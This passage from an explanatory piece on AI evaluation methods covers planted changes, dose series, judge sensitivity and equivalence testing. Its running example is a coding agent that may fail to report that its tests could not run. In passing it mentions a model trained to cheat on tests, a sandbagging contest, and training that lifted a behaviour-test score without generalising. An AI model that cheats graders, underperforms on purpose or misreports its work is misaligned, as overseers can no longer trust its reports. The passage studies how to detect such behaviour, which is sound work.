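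The design is a good model for testing a harness, but the results are weak evidence for the new test. The figure of 0.80 comes from one of three models used to interpret the answers. With the other two, the depression level changed by 0.07 and 0.00. Each figure is an average over only 15 simulated people, and the projective scores were very noisy. When only the framing changed, the depression levels agreed with the original ones no better than chance. If the scores before and after counselling were unrelated and each had a standard deviation of one level, the average change would have a standard error of about 0.37. A change of 0.80 would be a little over twice that.

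The projective tests may have been affected by framing too. With one interpreting model, 82% of the depression levels that changed in the interview moved down, which is as one-sided as the questionnaire's results on suicidal thoughts. The researchers knew which direction counselling was expected to move the simulated person, but they had no independent measure of how large the change should have been, so the experiment can't show which instrument was more accurate.

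### A dose series worked through

None of these studies introduced small changes of different sizes to find the size below which the harness misses them. As a hypothetical example of how to do this, suppose a developer trains a coding agent to admit in its final report when it couldn't run the tests. The harness uses tasks on which the tests can't run, and a judge model marks whether each report admits this. Before training, the agent admits it in 30% of reports.

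The developer first chooses an effect that would matter, a rise of ten percentage points in the behaviour itself. The score may register only part of that rise.

To find out how much the score registers, the developer collects 500 reports that admit the problem and 500 that don't, and has people confirm the labels. The judge recognises 70% of the admissions and wrongly finds an admission in 10% of the other reports. If the true rate is r, the average score is therefore

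0.7r + 0.1(1 − r) = 0.1 + 0.6r

A ten-point rise in behaviour raises the score by only six points. Detecting the change in behaviour takes about 930 reports per arm by the planning formula, compared with about 350 for a perfect judge.

The developer then mixes the two kinds of report in known proportions, draws many imaginary studies of 1,000 reports per arm from the mixtures, and runs the full analysis on each one. This is what the developer should expect to see:

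| Planted rise in admissions | Average score | Studies that report a difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 5% |
| 5 points | 31% | 31% |
| 10 points | 34% | 83% |
| 20 points | 40% | Over 99% |

The scores form a straight line when plotted against the dose, because the judge marks each report separately. A flat line would mean that the scorer does not detect admissions. A bend would mean that the harness treats mixtures differently, for example because the judge compares reports with one another. The last column tests the analysis and could reveal a coding error or a safeguard that blocks a verdict.

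Mixing finished reports doesn't test the scaffold. To test it, the developer can send a known share of new tasks to an agent instructed to admit missing tests, and the rest to the untrained agent. If the scaffold rewrites reports or cuts off their last lines, the score will rise by less than the linear prediction.

### Reporting the null

Now suppose the developer runs the real experiment with 1,000 reports from each agent. The judge finds admissions in 280 reports from the untrained agent and 291 from the trained one, a difference of 1.1 percentage points (90% confidence interval −2.2 to 4.4).

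These figures are for the score, so the developer divides them by 0.6 to estimate the change in behaviour. This gives a rise of 1.8 points, with an interval from −3.7 to 7.4. Without this step, the developer would claim to have ruled out any rise in the behaviour above 4.4 points, which the data don't support.

The usual equivalence test checks whether the 90% interval lies entirely within the margin, and this one does. The margin here is ten points either way. Pater describes a stricter version that uses a 95% interval, which runs from −4.8 to 8.4 and also passes. The figure of 0.6 is an estimate, with a 95% interval from about 0.55 to 0.65. At 0.55, the upper end of the 90% interval rises to 8.0, which is still within the margin, so the conclusion holds.

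The developer can then report that training changed the rate of admissions by less than ten points, and that the same harness detected a planted ten-point rise in 83% of simulated studies. This is far more useful than reporting "no significant effect", which is often mistaken for evidence of no effect. Pater cites a review of 88 medical papers that claimed equivalence between treatments. Of these, 67% based the claim on a failure to find a significant difference, and only 23% set a margin and tested it properly.

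What a researcher can conclude depends on the positive control as well as on the interval:

| Known change | Interval for the intervention | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | Includes zero and lies inside the margin | Any effect is too small to matter |
| Detected | Includes zero but extends past the margin | Inconclusive, and more runs would help |
| Not detected | Includes zero | A failed study, with no conclusion about the intervention |
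| Either | Excludes zero | The score changed, and the size and cause need checking |

A researcher who hasn't chosen a margin can still report a bound, such as "any rise is probably below 7.4 points", and let readers decide whether a smaller effect would matter. If there was also no positive control, the FDA's approach to QT studies suggests claiming less than the interval seems to allow. But allowing for a factor of two isn't enough if the harness can't detect the effect at all, so the researcher should at least explain how the behaviour could have changed the score.

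### Objections to planted changes

One objection to planted changes is that they are usually larger or cruder than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models' behaviours, which came from narrow training, may be easier to find than ones that emerge by themselves. Small doses answer only part of the objection, because a pass/fail scorer may detect a mixture in which 10% of reports change completely but miss a slight change in every report.

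In the invented example, if training raises the rate of admissions from 30% to 40%, but the trained agent phrases them more gently and the judge recognises only half of them, the score will be 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 26%. That is two points lower than before training. The dose series did not reveal this problem because its reports contained plainer admissions. The best protection is to have people label a sample of reports from both arms of the real experiment, without knowing which agent wrote them. It also helps to plant the change in several ways, including weak ones such as a shorter period of training.

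Researchers who look for a sensitive measure may also find one that gives false positives. If they apply ten unrelated scorers to the real results and report whichever shows the largest effect, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. If they instead use planted changes to settle on one scorer before looking at the real results, the false-alarm rate stays at 5%. Højmark and colleagues revised their measure after it failed on models of known type, and so risked fitting it to those models. They later applied the revised measure to a model that someone else had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

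A scorer fixed in advance can still respond to the wrong thing, such as the length of an answer. To detect this, researchers need changes that should have no effect, like irrelevant padding, the framing in the GenPT study or the harmless models in the sandbagging contest.

Finally, a model's score can improve because it was trained on cases like those in the test. In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues found that such training improved a model's score on a test of its behaviour but not on separate audits. The model really did behave better on the test, so forged submissions and dose series wouldn't have revealed that the improvement didn't carry over to the audits.

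Researchers can guard against this by measuring the effect again in a harness with different scenarios, preferably one that other people built. If the second harness shows no improvement, that is good evidence that training didn't generalise, but only if the harness can detect an improvement as large as the original one.
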